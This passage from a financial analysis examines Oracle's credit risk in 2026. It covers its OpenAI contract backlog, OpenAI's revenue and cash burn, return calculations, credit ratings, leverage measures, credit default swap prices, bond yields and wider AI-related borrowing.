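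S&P's estimate is consistent with that report. According to The Decoder's *S&P Global sees OpenAI as a "key credit risk" for Oracle*, S&P attributed roughly half of the $638 billion to OpenAI, which would be about $319 billion.

$300 billion spread evenly over five years is $60 billion a year, or $13.3 billion a year for each gigawatt. The payments will probably start lower and rise as sites open.

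So far OpenAI has paid Oracle much less than it would owe under the new contract. No customer accounted for 10% or more of Oracle's revenue in fiscal year 2026, so OpenAI's share was below $6.7 billion. Its average yearly bill under the contract would be about nine times that limit. Oracle's past results therefore show almost nothing about how it would cope if OpenAI stopped paying.

### OpenAI's revenue has stopped growing

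OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost 50% more than in the second. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributed the growth to new models, price cuts and a greater focus on AI agents. By the end of September, OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion. Annualized revenue is usually one month's revenue multiplied by 12, so it shows the current pace rather than a full year's actual revenue.

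OpenAI's annualized revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly 20% below its internal plan, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). The Journal partly blamed the poor reception of OpenAI's latest model. *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026), citing the same report, adds that neither consumers nor businesses had increased their spending as much as OpenAI expected.

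The shortfall barely affects 2026. OpenAI expects revenue of $35 billion for the year. It brought in about $22.4 billion in the first three quarters, and a fourth quarter at the current pace would add $12.5 billion, for a total of about $34.9 billion.

The problem is 2027, when OpenAI expects revenue to triple to about $105 billion. If it had started the year at the planned annualized revenue of about $62.5 billion, it would have needed to grow about 8% a month. Starting from $50 billion, it needs almost 12% a month and would have to end the year at about $190 billion annualized. OpenAI has grown that fast before, by 50% in a quarter (more than 14% a month), but it would now have to do so for a whole year.

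OpenAI told Fortune that its enterprise revenue pace doubled in the third quarter and that advertising was "scaling rapidly". Advertising revenue had reached an annualized $3 billion, which is small compared with the $55 billion of extra revenue OpenAI needs in 2027.

These figures all come from leaks or talks with investors and can be unreliable. According to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026), OpenAI reported annualized revenue in October that was $20 billion below what it had told investors a month earlier. Mark attributed the gap to an accounting difference. If that is right, OpenAI may not have lost any business.

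### How long OpenAI's cash will last

OpenAI spends more than twice its revenue. In the third quarter, it had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). Including share-based pay, which uses no cash, the loss was about $13.5 billion.

OpenAI's forecasts of its cash use have also been too low. It used $8 billion in 2025 and predicted in February that it would use $25 billion in 2026, according to 杨's *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reported in December that the 2026 figure would be $45 billion, 80% more than predicted, with another $40 billion to follow in 2027.

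But OpenAI has a large reserve. It held about $130 billion at the end of September. It used $3.7 billion in the first quarter, so the yearly forecast implies an average of about $14 billion in each of the other three. That would leave roughly $116 billion at the end of 2026, before any new funding. What remains a year later depends on revenue:

| OpenAI's revenue in 2027 | Cash used in 2027 | Cash left at the end of 2027 |
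|---|---|---|
| $105 billion (its forecast) | $40 billion | $76 billion |
| $80 billion | $65 billion | $51 billion |
| $50 billion (no growth) | $95 billion | $21 billion |

In the table, every dollar of missing revenue uses up another dollar of cash. This assumption overstates the cash used, because fewer customers would need less computing and OpenAI could cut other costs. Even with this assumption, OpenAI's cash lasts through 2027.

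The later years look worse. In July, OpenAI showed investors a forecast of negative $278 billion in free cash flow from 2026 to 2030, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'* (Dina, 2026). It had used about $31 billion of that by the end of September. The remaining $247 billion exceeds its reserve by $117 billion, so OpenAI would have to raise at least that much by 2030 even if it met its forecast. It expects its agreements for computing power to cost about $750 billion through 2030. Its Oracle bill would average $60 billion a year, which is more than OpenAI's current revenue.

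OpenAI could raise $117 billion, but it is now struggling to raise $20 billion. It had completed $11 billion of that round by early November and has since given investors more time, even after lowering both the amount and the valuation it sought. It has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. The Decoder also reported that SoftBank wanted to borrow $10 billion against its OpenAI shares but had to settle for $6 billion because lenders could not easily value an unlisted company.

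OpenAI plans to go public in 2027, which could solve much of this. Its competitor Anthropic listed in November and raised $81 billion according to 박, or more than $100 billion according to Dina. But Anthropic had third-quarter revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of only $567 million. Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to list below its current valuation of $1.25 trillion.

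If OpenAI runs short of cash, it will probably ask Oracle to accept lower or later payments before it stops paying. If OpenAI took only half of the $300 billion of computing, Oracle's backlog would shrink by $150 billion, or about 24%, and Oracle would have to find other customers for the capacity.

### What the other customers contribute

The other half of the backlog, also about $319 billion, is spread over many customers. Oracle named AMD, Meta, Nvidia, TikTok and xAI, the AI developer founded by Elon Musk, among its largest cloud customers alongside OpenAI when it announced its fundraising in February. Meta's contract is reportedly worth about $20 billion. Oracle has not published a figure for xAI. The total also includes software support and cloud applications, which thousands of ordinary companies and public bodies buy.

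Meta and Nvidia are very profitable and should have little trouble paying. xAI, like OpenAI, needs investors' money to pay for computing.

Oracle is trying to become less dependent on OpenAI. It signed $67 billion of AI contracts in the quarter to May 2026, at least $32 billion of it with four customers that each committed more than $8 billion. Most of the $67 billion came from customers who prepay for hardware or bring their own, which protects Oracle better if they later fail. But even if Oracle signed another $67 billion with other customers every quarter and nothing more with OpenAI, OpenAI's contract would still be about a third of the backlog after a year, before subtracting the revenue Oracle earned in the meantime.

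### What "in the high 20s" means

On the June call, a Deutsche Bank analyst asked Maxson how investors should judge Oracle's returns while it was spending so heavily. She answered that large projects earn a return on invested capital "in the high 20s" once their revenue has fully ramped up, according to Moomoo's machine-made transcript. She called her method a back-of-the-envelope calculation:

*Return = (operating profit after tax + yearly depreciation) ÷ total amount invested*

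Oracle has not published the figures for any project, but its spending plan for fiscal year 2027 can illustrate the formula. The example rests on these assumptions:

- Oracle invests $92.5 billion, the middle of its planned range, all at once, and all of it is its own money.
- The equipment brings in $30 billion of revenue a year from the start, close to Morningstar's estimate for the capacity.
- Operating profit is 35% of revenue, the middle of Magouyrk's range of 30% to 40%.
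- Oracle pays 20% tax, close to the 19.9% in its adjusted accounts for fiscal year 2026.
- All the equipment has a life of six years and is worthless afterward.

| | Billions of dollars per year |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 30.0 |
| Operating profit (35%) | 10.5 |
| Tax (20%) | −2.1 |
| Operating profit after tax | 8.4 |
| Depreciation ($92.5 billion ÷ 6) | +15.4 |
| **Cash earned** | **23.8** |

Dividing $23.8 billion by $92.5 billion gives 26%, slightly below Maxson's figure. After subtracting depreciation, the return is $8.4 billion divided by $92.5 billion, or 9%.

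Adding depreciation back is a normal way to get from profit to cash, but $15.4 billion of the yearly cash only returns the money Oracle invested. A project that earned no profit and just recovered its cost over six years would score 16.7% on Maxson's formula. The "high 20s" figure is therefore not comparable with the 5.70% interest on Oracle's ten-year bonds, because bondholders receive that interest in addition to getting their original loan back.

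The example also depends heavily on the revenue from each gigawatt. At a 35% margin, operating costs are $19.5 billion, including $15.4 billion of depreciation. The remaining $4.1 billion looks too low to cover rent, power and staff at nearly 3 gigawatts of data centers. Power alone would cost about $1.6 billion at an assumed $60 per megawatt-hour. Rent on 3 gigawatts would add another $6.6 billion if Oracle's leases that have not yet begun cost $15.3 billion a year and cover about 7 gigawatts, the planned size of Stargate.

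With those costs, the operating margin would be about 21%, and Maxson's formula would give 22%. Oracle would need more than $30 billion of revenue to reach her figure. The OpenAI contract may provide it, since 3 gigawatts at $13.3 billion per gigawatt would bring in $40 billion a year. With a 35% margin, that would leave $10.6 billion for rent, power and staff, which is much more plausible, and the formula would give 29%. Maxson's claim is believable for a project like OpenAI's, as long as OpenAI pays in full.

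### How long does the revenue have to last?

The internal rate of return is a better test because it accounts for how long the money keeps coming in. It is the yearly interest rate a lender would earn by lending the same amount and receiving the same payments. If Oracle put in $92.5 billion and got back $23.8 billion at the end of each of the next six years, the rate would be 14%.

The result changes a lot with the life of the revenue:

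| How long the revenue lasts | Return with $30 billion a year | Return with $40 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 10% | 14% |
| 6 years | 14% | 18% |
| 8 years | 19% | 23% |
| 8 years, at half price for the last 3 | 14% | 18% |

These figures use the assumptions listed above and hold operating costs other than depreciation constant. In the five-year case, Oracle scraps the equipment a year before it is fully depreciated and saves tax by deducting the remaining value. In the eight-year cases, it pays more tax in the last two years because it has no depreciation left to deduct. None of the cases includes rent that Oracle still owes after the equipment stops earning. Including it would lower the return, particularly in the five-year case.

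An investment is worthwhile only if its return exceeds the cost of the money. Suppose half the money is borrowed at 5.70%, or about 4.6% after tax, and the other half comes from shareholders who expect 12% a year. The average cost is then 8.3%. With $30 billion of revenue a year, Oracle's return would be well above that if the revenue lasted six years, but less than two percentage points above it if the revenue ended with a five-year contract. At the lower margin of 21%, the return would be only about 9% even if the revenue lasted six years.

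A delay would also lower the return in the $30 billion case, from 14% to 10.5% if revenue started a year late and then lasted six years.

Alex Haissl, an analyst at the brokerage Rothschild & Co Redburn, has doubted these returns since September 2025, when he started covering Oracle with a "sell" rating. He argued that in its very large contracts Oracle acts more like a financier than a cloud provider, and that investors were overvaluing the revenue. An ordinary cloud customer pays for software, storage and security as well as chips, and finds it hard to leave. A customer that rents a whole site mainly needs someone to buy and run the chips, so it has more bargaining power.

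The five-year figures partly support Haissl, because a 10% return is not far above what a lender could earn on a risky loan. The customers who bring their own chips are evidence against him. They don't need Oracle's money but chose Oracle anyway, and Maxson said margins on their contracts were as good as on the others or better. Oracle also invests less in these contracts, so the return by her formula would be higher. But the contracts are new, and the capacity for most of them is not yet running.

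### Evidence that demand will last

Magouyrk told analysts in June that demand was still "massively higher than supply". His best evidence was that customers were using 97.5% of Oracle's AI chips. In the context of the call, this most likely means that customers had rented the chips, not necessarily that they kept them busy. Full data centers show that Oracle is not overbuilding at present, but a long contract keeps a chip rented even if the customer would not sign that contract today.

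Renewals are more informative because the customer is free to leave. In the quarter to May, contracts with 59 customers, covering 30,500 chips, came up for renewal. Only 49% of the customers renewed, but they rented 92% of the chips. They averaged almost 1,000 chips each, compared with about 80 for those who left. Oracle quickly found new customers for most of the chips the others gave up.

The sample of 30,500 chips is small, however. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, together they use about 46 megawatts, while Oracle delivered more than 1,200 megawatts of new capacity in fiscal year 2026 alone. None of the giant contracts signed in 2025 will come up for renewal for years.

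There were also signs by December that the shortage was easing. Over the summer, Oracle had renewed or resold expiring chip rentals at prices 20% higher, but a headline on The Information's website now reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. Falling rates would reduce what Oracle could charge new customers, though not what current customers owe. The half-price case in the table covers this scenario.

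### Why Amazon, Google and Microsoft have less to fear

S&P worries most that Oracle would be left with huge data centers it could not fill if OpenAI collapsed. S&P considers Amazon, Google and Microsoft safer because they have more money in reserve and can use spare computing power themselves.

Google, for example, needs computing for its own search engine, video site and AI models. If it planned to add three gigawatts for its own use in a year and an outside customer gave back one, it could move its own work onto the returned chips and build only two. It would lose the customer's rent but save the cost of a new gigawatt. Oracle's own software needs far less computing, so Oracle would have to find another tenant.

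That would be hard at OpenAI's scale. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, one gigawatt supports about 670,000 chips. To fill that capacity, Oracle would need nearly 700 customers the size of those that renewed in the spring, or one of the few AI developers that can rent a whole site.

Oracle has some room to adjust. Magouyrk said Oracle's infrastructure is built for many tenants and that the company constantly moves capacity between them. As long as other customers are waiting for sites, Oracle could offer them OpenAI's space and postpone purchases elsewhere.

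Whether that works depends on why OpenAI fails. If it loses its customers to Anthropic or Google, those companies will need more computing, and Anthropic might rent what OpenAI gives up. But if businesses spend less on all AI, Oracle's other AI customers will want less capacity too. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would also suffer, and S&P expects that OpenAI's failure would seriously weaken even their balance sheets.

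## How risky do lenders think Oracle's debt is?

Rating agencies still consider Oracle's debt investment grade, but investors price it like junk. On December 4, 2026, insurance against an Oracle default over the next five years cost a record 3.85% a year. If that price covered only expected losses, it would imply a 27% chance of default. Investors probably expect a much lower chance, because the price also has to reward the seller.

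### How an agency rates a company

S&P, Moody's and Fitch rate most large companies, usually for a fee from the company itself. Their analysts look at the business, including how steady its revenue is and how much it depends on a few customers. They also forecast its leverage and cash flow for the next few years. A committee then decides on a grade. Each step on the scale is a notch, and the border with junk runs here:

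| | S&P and Fitch | Moody's |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest investment-grade notches | BBB+, BBB, BBB- | Baa1, Baa2, Baa3 |
| Highest junk notches | BB+, BB, BB- | Ba1, Ba2, Ba3 |

An agency also gives an outlook, which is the direction the rating is more likely to move over the next year or two. It often names a trigger too, such as a level of leverage that could lead to a cut. The committee still decides whether to cut, so a company can cross a trigger without losing its rating.

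Oracle's ratings were as follows in the autumn of 2026:

| Agency | Rating and outlook | Notches down to junk | Possible reasons for a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P | BBB-, stable | One | Leverage that stays above 4.5, no path to positive free cash flow by fiscal year 2029, or a worse view of AI |
| Moody's | Baa2, negative | Two | Heavy spending, uncertain funding, dependence on OpenAI |
| Fitch | BBB | Two | Leverage that stays above 3.5, or above 4 with rents included |

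### Why S&P cut the rating, but not to junk

S&P lowered Oracle from BBB to BBB- on July 9, 2026, a month after the June results. According to PPC Land, S&P admitted that it had underestimated how much the AI business would cost. S&P expects cloud infrastructure to grow from 27% of Oracle's revenue to almost 60% by fiscal year 2028. Software brings in steady payments from customers who rarely leave, while infrastructure needs a lot of money up front. This shift would make Oracle a riskier borrower even if its leverage stayed the same.

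Andrew Chang, the S&P analyst, told Ranganathan that he expected leverage to peak at 4.4 in the next two fiscal years. If Oracle's earnings came in 2% below his forecast and its debt did not change, leverage would reach the 4.5 trigger. A short breach would not be enough, though, because S&P looks for leverage that stays above the limit. Some reports give the trigger as 4, which was the limit for the old BBB rating. One of them is 金融界's *甲骨文(ORCL.US)重返债市！拟发100亿美元债券，为AI基建“补血”* (2026), a Chinese report on Oracle's November bond sale.

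Oracle's finances are already too weak for investment grade by S&P's own account. On a July 13 call, S&P's analysts described Oracle and SpaceX as "both no doubt outliers for investment-grade" (Koharki, 2026, *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*). They kept Oracle at investment grade because they expect it to collect cash in the third, fourth and fifth years of its AI contracts, and they wanted to give it time to prove that.

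Koharki, an accounting professor at Purdue University, thinks S&P is too generous. He points out that S&P forecasts a 412% rise in Oracle's debt from 2022 to 2028 but only a 271% rise in its interest costs. Oracle's average interest rate would have to fall by about 28%, which makes little sense for a borrower whose credit is getting worse. Leases may explain the gap, because S&P counts them as debt while Oracle's accounts record most of their cost as rent rather than interest. Koharki's stronger objection is that S&P kept the rating because of the cash it expects Oracle to earn after 2027, even though it called its view of those years limited.

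### Moody's and Fitch have not moved

Moody's has had a negative outlook on Oracle since July 28, 2025, when it estimated that the company's leverage ratio was already above 4, according to Investing.com's *Moody's revises Oracle's outlook to negative amid AI expansion* (2025). Moody's confirmed the Baa2 rating and negative outlook on November 2, 2026, as Oracle prepared to sell $10 billion of bonds. 东方财富网's *穆迪确认甲骨文“Baa2”高级无担保债务评级 维持负面展望* (2026), a Chinese news report, says Moody's expects Oracle's AI program to cost more than $500 billion in total, including chips and leased buildings.

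Moody's also put Oracle's free cash flow for the 12 months to August at minus $35 billion, compared with about minus $29 billion by Oracle's own measure. The difference is almost certainly Oracle's dividend of nearly $6 billion a year, which only Moody's subtracts. The same adjustment explains the figures for fiscal year 2025. Oracle reported minus $0.4 billion and paid $4.7 billion in dividends, which together make the minus $5.1 billion that Moody's gave.

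Fitch set its triggers in February. In July, Lindsay Tyler, a credit analyst at Morgan Stanley, warned that a second agency might cut Oracle to the lowest investment-grade rating by the end of 2026. That had not happened when Oracle sold the November bonds, and their prospectus still listed Fitch's rating as BBB, 金融界 reported. Oracle still had investment-grade ratings in late November.

### Is leverage 3.6, 4.3, 5 or 9.3?

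The four figures, all published since February 2026, differ because analysts define debt and earnings differently and because one figure is a forecast.

The simplest version of the ratio takes both debt and EBITDA from Oracle's accounts. Operating income of $20.6 billion, depreciation of $7.6 billion and amortization of $1.7 billion add up to EBITDA of $29.9 billion for fiscal year 2026. Oracle's borrowing of $129.5 billion is 4.3 times that.

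S&P's 3.6 is for the same date, the end of May. S&P usually makes these changes:

- It adds leases that have begun, because rent is a fixed obligation much like a loan payment.
- It subtracts cash, which Oracle could use to repay debt.
- It adds rent back to earnings, since it has already counted the leases as debt.
- It adds back pay in the form of shares, which uses no cash.

Applying them to Oracle's accounts gives almost exactly 3.6. The other rows in the table start from the same figures:

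| Method | Debt, billions of dollars | Earnings, billions of dollars | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 129.5 | 29.9 | 4.3 |
| S&P's usual adjustments | 129.5 + 37.9 leases − 31.9 cash = 135.5 | 29.9 + 3.0 rent + 4.8 share pay = 37.7 | 3.6 |
| The same, without subtracting cash | 167.4 | 37.7 | 4.4 |
| The same, plus leases not yet begun and power contracts | 167.4 + 164 + 13.3 = 344.7 | 37.7 | 9.1 |

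S&P's figure is the lowest mainly because of how it treats cash and share pay. If it counted share pay as an ordinary cost, leverage would be 4.1. PPC Land reported that S&P also adds the $260 billion of leases that have not begun, but it cannot have added all of them to the May figure, or leverage would have been almost 11. It probably adds them as they start, which would help explain why it expects leverage to rise to 4.4.

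Moody's normally does not subtract cash, so the third row is closer to its method. Its figure of nearly 5 is a February forecast of the level Oracle's leverage could temporarily reach as the company borrowed more. In November, Moody's had put Oracle's leverage, as it then stood, at more than 4.

The highest figure comes from *AI Patient Zero*, a November newsletter article by Dubitsky (2026), who has argued since December 2025 that Oracle could become the largest fallen angel in history. He adds $300 billion of leases and purchase contracts to $135 billion of debt and arrives at leverage of 9.3. He concludes that Oracle's rating is six notches too high, which implies a rating of about B-. The last row of the table comes close to his leverage figure by counting future leases at their discounted value, $164 billion.

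Dubitsky counts future rent but not future revenue, so Oracle's leverage should never get near 9 if the sites open on time and customers pay. But if OpenAI could not pay, Oracle would still owe the rent without the earnings to cover it, and 9.3 would be a better guide to its leverage than 3.6.

### The price of insuring Oracle's debt

A credit default swap works much like an insurance policy on a bond. At 385 basis points, a buyer pays $385,000 a year to protect $10 million of Oracle's bonds. If Oracle defaults and the bonds are then worth 40 cents on the dollar, the seller covers the $6 million loss. The buyer doesn't have to own any bonds, so investors also use swaps to bet that a company's credit will get worse.

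The price of five-year protection on Oracle rose almost fivefold in about a year:

| Date | Price in basis points |
|---|---|
| Peak in the 2008 financial crisis | 198 |
| Mid-November 2025 | 80 |
| March 2026 | 199 (during the day) |
| July 20, 2026 | 203 (during the day) |
| Around the start of August 2026 | 215 |
| Early October 2026 | about 320 |
| November 12, 2026 | about 300 |
| November 24 to 25, 2026 | 356 to 377 |
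| December 4, 2026 | 385 |

These prices come from several data firms, so differences of a few points mean little. The 2008 peak is from TechSpot's *Oracle's credit risk is spiking*, and the price of 80 is from Axios' *Investors sour on Big Tech debt amid AI arms race* (2025). GMT8 Press cited Bloomberg for the March price. The July 20 figure is from 东方财富网's *AI信贷市场已现“恐慌迹象”* (2026). Ranganathan called the later price of 215 an 18-year high, but it was also above the 2008 peak, so it was probably the highest price ever at that point.

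The October figure comes from 金融界 and the November 12 figure from Dubitsky. The price had eased slightly by November 12, after Oracle promised to limit its new fundraising, but it soon rose again. 东方财富网's *甲骨文5年期信用违约互换（CDS）上涨17个基点至356个基点的历史高位* (2026) reported 356 basis points on the morning of November 25 in China, which was still November 24 in New York. *Credit Markets Brand Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) And SpaceX (NASDAQ: SPCX) As Junk* (Scott, 2026) gave 377 for November 25 and cited IFR's view that such a price implies a junk rating. Swaps on Oracle's large competitors cost about 80 in the summer.

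The December record for the price of insuring Oracle's debt was 384.87 basis points, up 21.27 in a day, according to a Reuters report that BriefTea summarized in *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*. The rise followed news that OpenAI's revenue was about 20% below its target. Oracle's shares closed 9.4% lower.

### What chance of default does the price imply?

The seller of a swap breaks even when the yearly payments match the expected loss. The usual assumption is that bondholders recover 40% of their money in a default, so the seller loses the other 60%:

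*Yearly chance of default = price ÷ (1 − recovery) = 3.85% ÷ 0.60 = 6.4%*

The standard model applies this risk continuously, which gives Oracle a 1 − e^(−5 × 0.064), or about 27%, chance of defaulting within five years. Coleman (2026), in *ORCL*, gives 29% for five years and 53% for ten.

The result depends on the assumed recovery, which nobody knows in advance:

| Share of their money bondholders recover | Chance of default per year | Chance over five years |
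|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.8% | 21% |
| 40% | 6.4% | 27% |
| 60% | 9.6% | 38% |

At a given price, a higher recovery implies a higher chance of default. The seller loses less in each default, so defaults must be more likely for the seller to break even.

Even if the assumed recovery were right, 27% would overstate the chance of default that investors expect. Sellers charge extra for taking the risk, because otherwise they would only break even on average. They probably charge a lot for Oracle, which would be most likely to default in an AI crash, when their other investments would also be losing money. If this extra charge made up half of the 385 basis points, the implied chance of default over five years would be about 15%, but the real split is unknown. As a rough comparison, only a few percent of companies rated BBB- have historically defaulted within five years.

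Demand from banks also raises the price of swaps on Oracle. Banks that lend to the developers of Oracle's data centers buy these swaps to protect themselves, according to Treasury & Risk (2025). Trading in them reached about $9.2 billion in the ten weeks to December 5, 2025, compared with $410 million a year earlier. These banks may pay more for the protection than they think it is worth if buying it lets them keep lending.

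Other investors use Oracle's swaps to protect themselves against trouble in AI generally. John Lloyd, a credit fund manager, said in March that the swaps' price was rising because of how much borrowing AI needs, not because of a poor opinion of Oracle's own business. His explanation was more convincing when the price was 199 than when it was 385, and by December the bad news was about Oracle's largest customer.

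### Bond yields have risen too

Bond yields offer a check on the swap price because many bond buyers are not hedging. A bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer would earn at today's price if Oracle paid everything it owed. When investors become more worried, they pay less for the bond and its yield rises.

In July 2026, Oracle's ten-year bonds yielded about 6.5%, The Next Web reported, closer to the average for BB bonds than for BBB. By early August, its yields were between 7% and 8%. Oracle then had to pay rates like these itself when it sold $10 billion of new bonds on November 2. EconoTimes' *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes* (2026) lists the terms, which were far worse than in February:

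| Approximate length of loan | Rate, February 2026 | Rate, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | – | 7.00% |
| 5 years | 4.95% | 7.45% |
| 7 years | 5.35% | 7.85% |
| 10 years | 5.70% | 8.00% |
| 20 years | 6.55% | 8.65% |

Oracle pays about $777 million a year in interest on the $10 billion of new bonds, an average of 7.8%. At February's average of 5.8%, it would pay nearly $200 million a year less.

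On December 4, the yield on Oracle's bonds due in 2031 reached a record 8.47%, according to Tradeweb data in 东方财富网's *甲骨文2031年到期美元债收益率升至8.47% 创历史新高* (2026). That was about one percentage point more than Oracle had agreed to pay on five-year bonds a month earlier. Investors who bought five-year bonds in February have lost more. At a yield of 8.47%, a bond that pays 4.95% and falls due in early 2031 is worth about 88 cents on the dollar.

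The bond and swap markets price Oracle's risk roughly similarly. Subtracting the swap price of 3.85% from the bond yield leaves 4.6%, close to the 4.45% that ten-year US government bonds yielded in June. If government yields have not changed much since then, bondholders are charging about as much for the risk as swap sellers. So hedging by banks cannot be the main reason for the high swap price, unless it has also lowered bond prices. Both the bond yield and the swap price include a reward for taking risk, so the yield doesn't confirm the 27%.

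### What would happen if Oracle fell to junk?

If S&P cut Oracle's rating to BB+, that rating would be junk, but Oracle would stay in the main index of investment-grade bonds. Bloomberg, which runs the index, uses the middle of the three agencies' ratings, and that would still be BBB if Moody's and Fitch left theirs unchanged. Moody's or Fitch would also have to cut by two notches before Oracle dropped out.

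If that happened, funds that copy the index would have to sell. So would many insurers and pension funds, although their rules often give them time to find a buyer. In July, Oracle had $117 billion of bonds in the index, more than any other non-financial company except Amazon. If owners tried to sell a tenth of them at once, they would be offering $11.7 billion of bonds, more than Oracle sold in its November bond sale.

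Junk-bond funds would buy some of these bonds, but probably at a lower price. Investors already expect a downgrade, so much of that fall in price has happened, and the bonds now yield as much as junk. The selling would hurt Oracle less than its bondholders, because Oracle would pay a higher rate only on new bonds. If it replaced $7 billion of maturing debt in a year at a rate two percentage points higher, its yearly interest bill would rise by $140 million.

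Other borrowing becomes more expensive right after a downgrade. The interest rate on Oracle's $10 billion bank credit line depends on the company's credit rating. If Oracle used the whole line, every extra quarter of a percentage point would cost it $25 million a year. When S&P downgraded Oracle in July, it also lowered the company's short-term rating from A-2 to A-3. That makes it harder for Oracle to sell commercial paper, which companies use to borrow for a few weeks or months. A junk rating would shut Oracle out of most of that market.

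A downgrade would probably hurt Oracle more by disrupting its data centers than by raising the interest on its own debt. Developers would have more trouble borrowing against a promise of rent from a junk-rated tenant. A developer that could not get a loan would have to delay its site or ask Oracle to help pay for it, and Oracle rents its buildings partly to avoid that cost. Oracle has also warned that a downgrade could affect its lease terms, but the contracts are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether landlords could demand higher rent or a deposit.

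### Can Oracle keep its pledge?

Oracle has repeatedly promised to keep its investment-grade rating. Magouyrk made the promise in December 2025, and investors believed him enough to place record orders for the $25 billion of bonds sold in February. Bloomberg Law's *Oracle $25 Billion Bond Sale Helps Ease Fears of AI Debt Wave* (2026) linked that demand to Oracle's announcement that it would also raise about $25 billion in equity. David Brown, a portfolio manager at Neuberger Berman, which owns Oracle bonds, told Ranganathan in August that he still expected Oracle to manage its debt to keep the rating.

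S&P also takes Oracle's pledge into account. It cited the convertible preferred shares and the planned share sale as evidence, and it expects Oracle to issue more shares if its finances weaken. Dubitsky mocked this in November, writing that a company apparently only has to promise to stay investment grade. That is unfair to S&P, since Oracle had by then raised billions of dollars from shareholders at falling prices. But Oracle still pays almost $6 billion a year in dividends, which it could cut if keeping its rating were its top priority.

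How much the pledge is worth depends on how large a miss Oracle has to correct. It could easily correct a small one by selling shares. Based on S&P's earnings figure of about $38 billion, raising $3.8 billion from shareholders and using it to repay debt would lower Oracle's leverage by 0.1. At November's sale price of $116, that would take about 32 million new shares, increasing the June share count by 1.1%.

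If leverage were at the expected peak of 4.4 and earnings then fell by 20%, leverage would rise to 5.5. To bring it back to 4.5, Oracle would have to raise about $30 billion by selling shares, or 260 million shares at $116. The share price would probably be much lower by then, so Oracle would have to sell many more. S&P could still cut the rating because it had lost confidence in the AI industry, and selling shares would not fix that.

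## Who else was borrowing for AI in 2026?

Almost every large company that builds AI data centers borrowed in 2026. By late November, borrowers worldwide had taken on $599 billion of AI-related debt that year, more than two and a half times the total for 2025. Oracle's own bonds totaled $35 billion, about 6% of this. Amazon sold more bonds than Oracle and had a larger cash shortfall in the autumn, but it could more easily afford the debt. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all had leverage below 1, while Oracle's was 4.3.

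### How large was the borrowing?

On June 10, the day Oracle published its results, Morgan Stanley forecast that AI-related debt sales would more than double in 2026, to nearly $570 billion. It estimated that borrowers had sold about $236 billion of that debt by the end of May, according to Reuters' *Global AI debt issuance to top $500 billion in 2026* (2026).

The following week, JPMorgan's bond analysts said data-center debt was the largest driver of that year's near-record borrowing. They counted $165 billion borrowed by hyperscalers, data centers and chip companies, already $27 billion more than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *After $86 billion IPO, SpaceX to borrow $20 billion* (2026). Investment-grade companies overall sold $658 billion of dollar bonds from January to March, a total exceeded only in the spring of 2020, as MUFG's *Resilient USD Issuance Markets Post Record First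 Quarter* (2026) reported.

JPMorgan's count ends about two weeks later than Morgan Stanley's but is $71 billion lower, probably because it leaves out many loans and private deals. Later counts differ just as much. Goldman Sachs had tracked nearly $500 billion by August, according to dwealth.news' *The AI Investment Story Moves from Equity to Debt* (2026). A narrower count of bonds from hyperscalers and data-center developers reached almost $368 billion by late October, according to 金融界's *AI融资热潮席卷全球债市！年内发行规模达6.61万亿美元创历史新高 科技巨头成借债主力* (2026). The $599 billion figure comes from 金融界's *全球AI相关债务发行今年迄今达5990亿美元 较2025年全年翻倍有余* (2026). The highest figure, more than $680 billion, comes from the November stability report of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, as cited in Lichtenberg's *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (2026).

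| Who counted | Up to | Billions of dollars | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | End of May | 236 | AI-related debt worldwide |
| JPMorgan | Mid-June | 165 | Hyperscalers, data centers and chip companies |
| Goldman Sachs | August | Nearly 500 | AI-related debt |
| 金融界, October | Late October | 368 | Bonds from hyperscalers and data-center developers |
| Federal Reserve | October | More than 680 | Public debt and some private securities tied to advanced computing |
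| 金融界, November | November 29 | 599 | Investment-grade debt, junk bonds, junk-rated loans and private debt |

The Fed includes private securities that large institutions can trade among themselves, but leaves out those that a company places directly with a few investors, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026). The Fed's total is higher than the $599 billion estimate even though it stops a month earlier, so it must count more kinds of borrowers. Adding the two totals would count most of the debt twice.

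Morgan Stanley's forecast of $570 billion was too low if its definition is close to the one used for the $599 billion figure. To reach the forecast, borrowers needed to sell about $48 billion of debt a month from June to December, almost the same pace as in the first five months. They sold $115 billion in June, the most in any month of 2026, and $80 billion in November.

June, when Oracle announced its plan to raise $40 billion, was the busiest month of the year for AI borrowing. Lenders still had plenty of money. Investment-grade companies had sold $175 billion of bonds that month by June 26, a record for June, and Nvidia and SpaceX accounted for $50 billion of it, according to *AI Is Taking Over The Bond Market Too* (Farran, 2026).

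### The largest borrowers

Amazon sold the most bonds of the large cloud companies and had become the world's fourth-largest bond issuer by late October. The figures for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta come from 中财网's *科技巨头万亿发债推AI基建 信用市场风险与机遇并存* (2026), a Chinese news report, and those for Oracle add its November sale to the one in February:

| Company | Bonds sold in 2026 | Known sales |
|---|---|---|
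| Amazon | About $63 billion | – |
| Alphabet | $45 billion | Nearly $35 billion in February, including a 100-year bond |
| Oracle | $35 billion | $25 billion in February, $10 billion in November |
| Meta | $25 billion | – |
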